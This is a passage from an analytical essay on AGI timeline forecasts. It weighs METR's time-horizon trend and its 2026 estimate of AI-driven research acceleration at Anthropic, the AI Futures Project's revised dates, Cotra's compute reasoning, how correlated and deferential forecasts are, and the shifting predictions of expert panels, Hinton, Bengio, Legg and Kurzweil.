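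The forecast date also depends on which tasks are measured. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's set. The horizon is perhaps two or three times shorter than on METR's set for randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, which shifts a date by a year and a half at the fast rate and by two and a half years at the slow one.

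Because of these problems, Lifland and his co-authors added two other measures in August 2026: AI companies' revenue and *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. They prefer uplift. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they track uplift minus 1 and extend its growth until it reaches the level they expect of an automated coder.

### The speed of one lab

In November 2026 many people changed their dates in response to a different kind of measurement. METR had spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, computing budgets, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in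 October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

Five days later the AI Futures Project responded with *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). They forecast two events. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All of the authors now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The second is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which they give a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. A chart in Way Into AI's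 *What mattered · week 47* (2026) puts the authors' individual dates for this second event between September 2027 and September 2028.

AGI doesn't require beating the top experts, so if the forecasters are right, AGI should arrive by then. They used several methods to estimate the date for the AI researcher.

| What they extended | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running | July or September 2027 |
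| Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's graph of how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Growth in uplift for each point gained on an index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Their older model, keeping only the runs that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods depend on information about the same company in the same year, so the agreement among so many rows is less impressive than it looks. If Anthropic's staff overrate how much AI helps them, or if METR's estimate is too high, several rows would change at once.

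The last row keeps only the runs that match, so it relies on the model in the range where it has just predicted badly. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. The authors looked for reasons for the failure and came to no strong conclusions.

The weight the November report deserves depends on METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up, and that estimate is fragile. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. If AI accounts for 80% of that smaller speed-up, its contribution is 1.4^0.8, or about 1.3. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that year.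 A figure of 1.3 is at the top of his range, so it would have added little new information.

METR had other reasons for its conclusion, but readers can't check them because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

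### Where computing power still comes in

These forecasts don't require an estimate of how fast a brain computes, but the growth of computing power still matters to them, as Ajeya Cotra's analysis of the same report shows. Cotra, who wrote the 2020 biological anchors forecast, now works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats AI capability as the product of two things, the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before and capability grows twice as fast, algorithms have to supply all the extra growth. We can check this with the growth rates that Epoch measured, 3.6-fold a year for computing and about threefold for algorithms:

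old growth, in natural logarithms: 1.28 (computing) + 1.10 (algorithms) = 2.38

twice that: 4.76, of which algorithms must supply 4.76 − 1.28 = 3.48

So algorithms would have to improve about 3.2 times as fast as before. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and widens the range to 2–3 times because METR's estimate is uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra reasons that if labour and computing power matter equally, speeding up the discovery of algorithms by a given factor takes the square of that factor in labour, so a two- to threefold speedup takes 4 to 9 times as much. Good ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so sustaining the faster pace might now take a tenfold increase in labour. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, although her estimate could easily be several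 times too high or too low and the staff were guessing.

Computing power therefore matters in both training and experiments. It probably also drove METR's trend in time horizons, because companies were scaling up their training runs very quickly in the years the trend covers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future, so they set later dates.

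A long interruption in the supply of chips would therefore delay both the old dates and the new ones. But unlike the old dates, the new ones also reflect how much companies choose to spend. And if Moravec was wrong about the retina or Kurzweil about neural connections, that would not change how long a task Mythos can finish. The errors in the new forecasts are only partly correlated with those in the old ones, so the new measurements give some separate support to the idea that AGI could arrive soon.

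### Many readers of one report

The new forecasts are much more closely tied to each other. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, Paul Christiano and Dwarkesh Patel were among those who reconsidered their dates in response to METR's report, and that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The article came out two weeks after METR's report, so Sentinel was probably reacting to the same news.

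Ten forecasts with an error correlation of 0.9 carry as much information as 1.1 independent ones, according to the formula for correlated forecasts. The correlation here could well be that high. When METR reports that research has doubled in speed, it is fairly predictable that people who already trust METR will bring their dates forward, and predictable agreement adds little support by Barnett's test.

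Their surprise is stronger evidence than their agreement. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%. So they were not looking for evidence to fit a date in 2027. That is a reason to take METR's finding seriously, but it is still only one good piece of evidence, however many people write about it.

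Forecasters were changing their dates in the same direction even before METR's report. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* shows that several people's dates moved earlier in 2023 and 2024 and mostly later in 2025. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. People with separate evidence would not usually change direction together.

The AI Futures Project went through the same cycle. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), depicts superhuman AI arriving in 2027. That was the authors' most likely year at publication, though their medians were somewhat later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presented a new version of their model, which moved their dates three to five years later. They attributed most of this change to improvements in the model rather than to events in the world.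 By the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in November the whole group settled on 2027 for the AI researcher. These forecasts are for slightly different events, but if redesigning the model can move a date by three to five years, it is hard to treat the difference between 2027 and 2030 as meaningful.

The AI Futures Project also resembles Legg, who chose 2025 before he worked out most of his argument for it. The project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* quotes the April 2025 version of its method, which extends METR's trend until AI can do the work of the best engineers. But the team has said that it had formed its views and mostly finished writing *AI 2027* before METR published the trend. As with Legg's neuroscience, the trend supports the date less than it would have if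 the team had started from the trend.

The people involved know each other well. Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland for help with her post on METR's report. The acknowledgements of an earlier Redwood Research post, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, include Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland. They don't have to share an opinion, since that post argues that Anthropic's prediction will probably fail. Still, they read each other's drafts, and they could all miss a mistake that seems natural to them.

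### Whom people follow

Someone outside this circle usually has to rely on someone inside it. Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, studied this reliance by asking users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI forecasts, whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. The survey, held in October 2022, was open to anyone, and 91 users responded.

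The respondents most often named themselves, meaning their own independent impression, and Cotra, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, came next. Clarke had expected fewer people to claim an independent view, and suspected that some did so because it sounds impressive. He also suspected that some of the people named less often were deferring to those named more often, in which case people defer more than the survey shows.

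The survey is four years old and covered a small group of volunteers. But Cotra, Kokotajlo and Christiano all responded publicly to METR's report in November 2026, so someone who still followed those three would hear three experts respond to the same study.

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke asks people to name the person they rely on instead of just saying "median 2040", because otherwise a listener may count the same opinion several times. One forecaster who commented on *Broad Timelines* usually gives probabilities closer to a personal view than to an all-things-considered one, "to avoid deference cascades", but admits that the two are hard to separate after talking to so many people. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* did not try to separate them, and described their own medians by saying which were closer to Lifland's and which to Kokotajlo's.

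### A panel that expects 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a wider range of people, including AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, and *superforecasters*, who have excellent records at predicting political and economic events. In April and May 2026 it asked this panel about an AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

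The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047. Without that assumption, the dates are later. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80% gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their unconditional median is around 2057.

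The event is harder than AGI as most of the earlier forecasters described it. A machine could do what people typically can without beating nine out of ten lawyers, accountants and architects at their own jobs. The question is also about when the panel will *agree*, and Legg predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived when it did. Questions of this kind can also confuse people who report the results. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier report because of one, according to a note under its *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

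A more serious objection is that the panel has so far underestimated the speed of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of about three hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured one that long in spring 2026. The median expert expected eight hours by 2030. Even at METR's original doubling rate, a three-hour horizon in May 2026 would reach eight hours by February 2027.

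AI's progress in mathematics surprised people even more. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

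Todd had a stake in the result to some extent, since he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. But he counts his own failures, and the numbers are hard to dispute. It is less clear what they show about jobs. He agrees that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and the institute's question is about matching professionals across the whole economy. The panel may be bad at predicting benchmarks but still be right that the last few occupations will take decades.

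Forecasters who expected fast progress erred in the other direction. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027* in February 2026, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

Opinion also varies widely between these groups. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that, as of February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction website, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. The Metaculus figures and the panel's dates are older than METR's report, and some of these forecasters have probably changed their forecasts since. But most forecasters still do not expect AGI in the late 2020s.

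### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the early work on deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind today's AI. For most of their careers they expected human-level AI much later than Legg did. In May 2023 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he used to think it was 30 to 50 years away or more. He now guessed 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. Bengio had expected it to take decades or even centuries, but that summer he also said 5 to 20 years.

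Their change of mind is better evidence than Legg's agreement with Kurzweil. They knew the field as well as anyone and had doubted optimistic forecasts for years, so they did not accept early dates automatically. They changed their minds after using language models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, which earlier forecasters could not have seen. In Goldman's terms, they seem to have been more likely to agree if the date was right than if it was wrong.

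Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's forecasts are not independent of each other. The two are old colleagues who gave the same range after seeing the same systems within months of each other. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, also saw those systems and still doubted that language models would lead to human-level AI.

They also didn't move to Legg's date. Their range of five to 20 years from 2023 runs from 2028 to 2043, with a midpoint in 2035 or 2036, so the late 2020s are at its early end. Their shift is good evidence that AGI won't take another century, but rather weak evidence for 2028 over 2038.

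### The dates that never moved

In December 2025 Legg said on a Google DeepMind podcast that there was a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people typically can. "Full AGI" would cover everything human minds can do, including the work of exceptional scientists and artists. This is the same forecast he gave in 2011, with a clearer description of the event, so it doesn't give the earlier forecast separate support.

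But repeating the number does imply something new. A log-normal curve through Legg's 2011 answers gives about a 39% chance of AGI by the end of 2025 and 50% by the end of 2028. Once 2025 had passed without AGI, the same curve gave only about an 18% chance of it in the next three years (11 of the remaining 61 percentage points). When Legg said 50% again, he had in effect become much more optimistic than his old curve implied, or was forecasting an easier event. He presumably changed because of what he had seen AI do, which is the same evidence everyone else is using.

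Kurzweil's book helped set Legg on the path to DeepMind, so the early forecasts played some part in producing the modern AI that this evidence is based on. That influence would not make the measurements wrong, because a test of whether a model can finish a three-hour task is equally accurate whoever inspired the people who built the model.

Kurzweil has treated other people's changing dates as confirmation of his own. In talks and in *The Singularity is Nearer*, he recalls that his 1999 prediction prompted a Stanford conference, where most of the experts thought human-level AI would take about a hundred years. He then points out that expert opinion has since moved much closer to 2029.

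Kurzweil has a point about the experts who said a hundred years. Most of them would now give a much earlier date, and he deserves credit for taking the right side when it was unpopular. But Moravec, who gave a date of 2040 in 1999, and Vinge, whose range began in 2005, were on the same side. The change in opinion is evidence for "decades" over "a century", but not for Kurzweil's year in particular.

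Forecasts have also moved past some dates and not yet reached others. The median on Metaculus was once 50 years away, and by February 2026 it was 2033. It must have passed close to 2040, where it would have matched Sutton's date. If it keeps falling, it will reach 2029 and seem to confirm Kurzweil's. The AI Futures Project's forecast has already moved past 2029 to 2027, and it could move back again, as it did in 2025.
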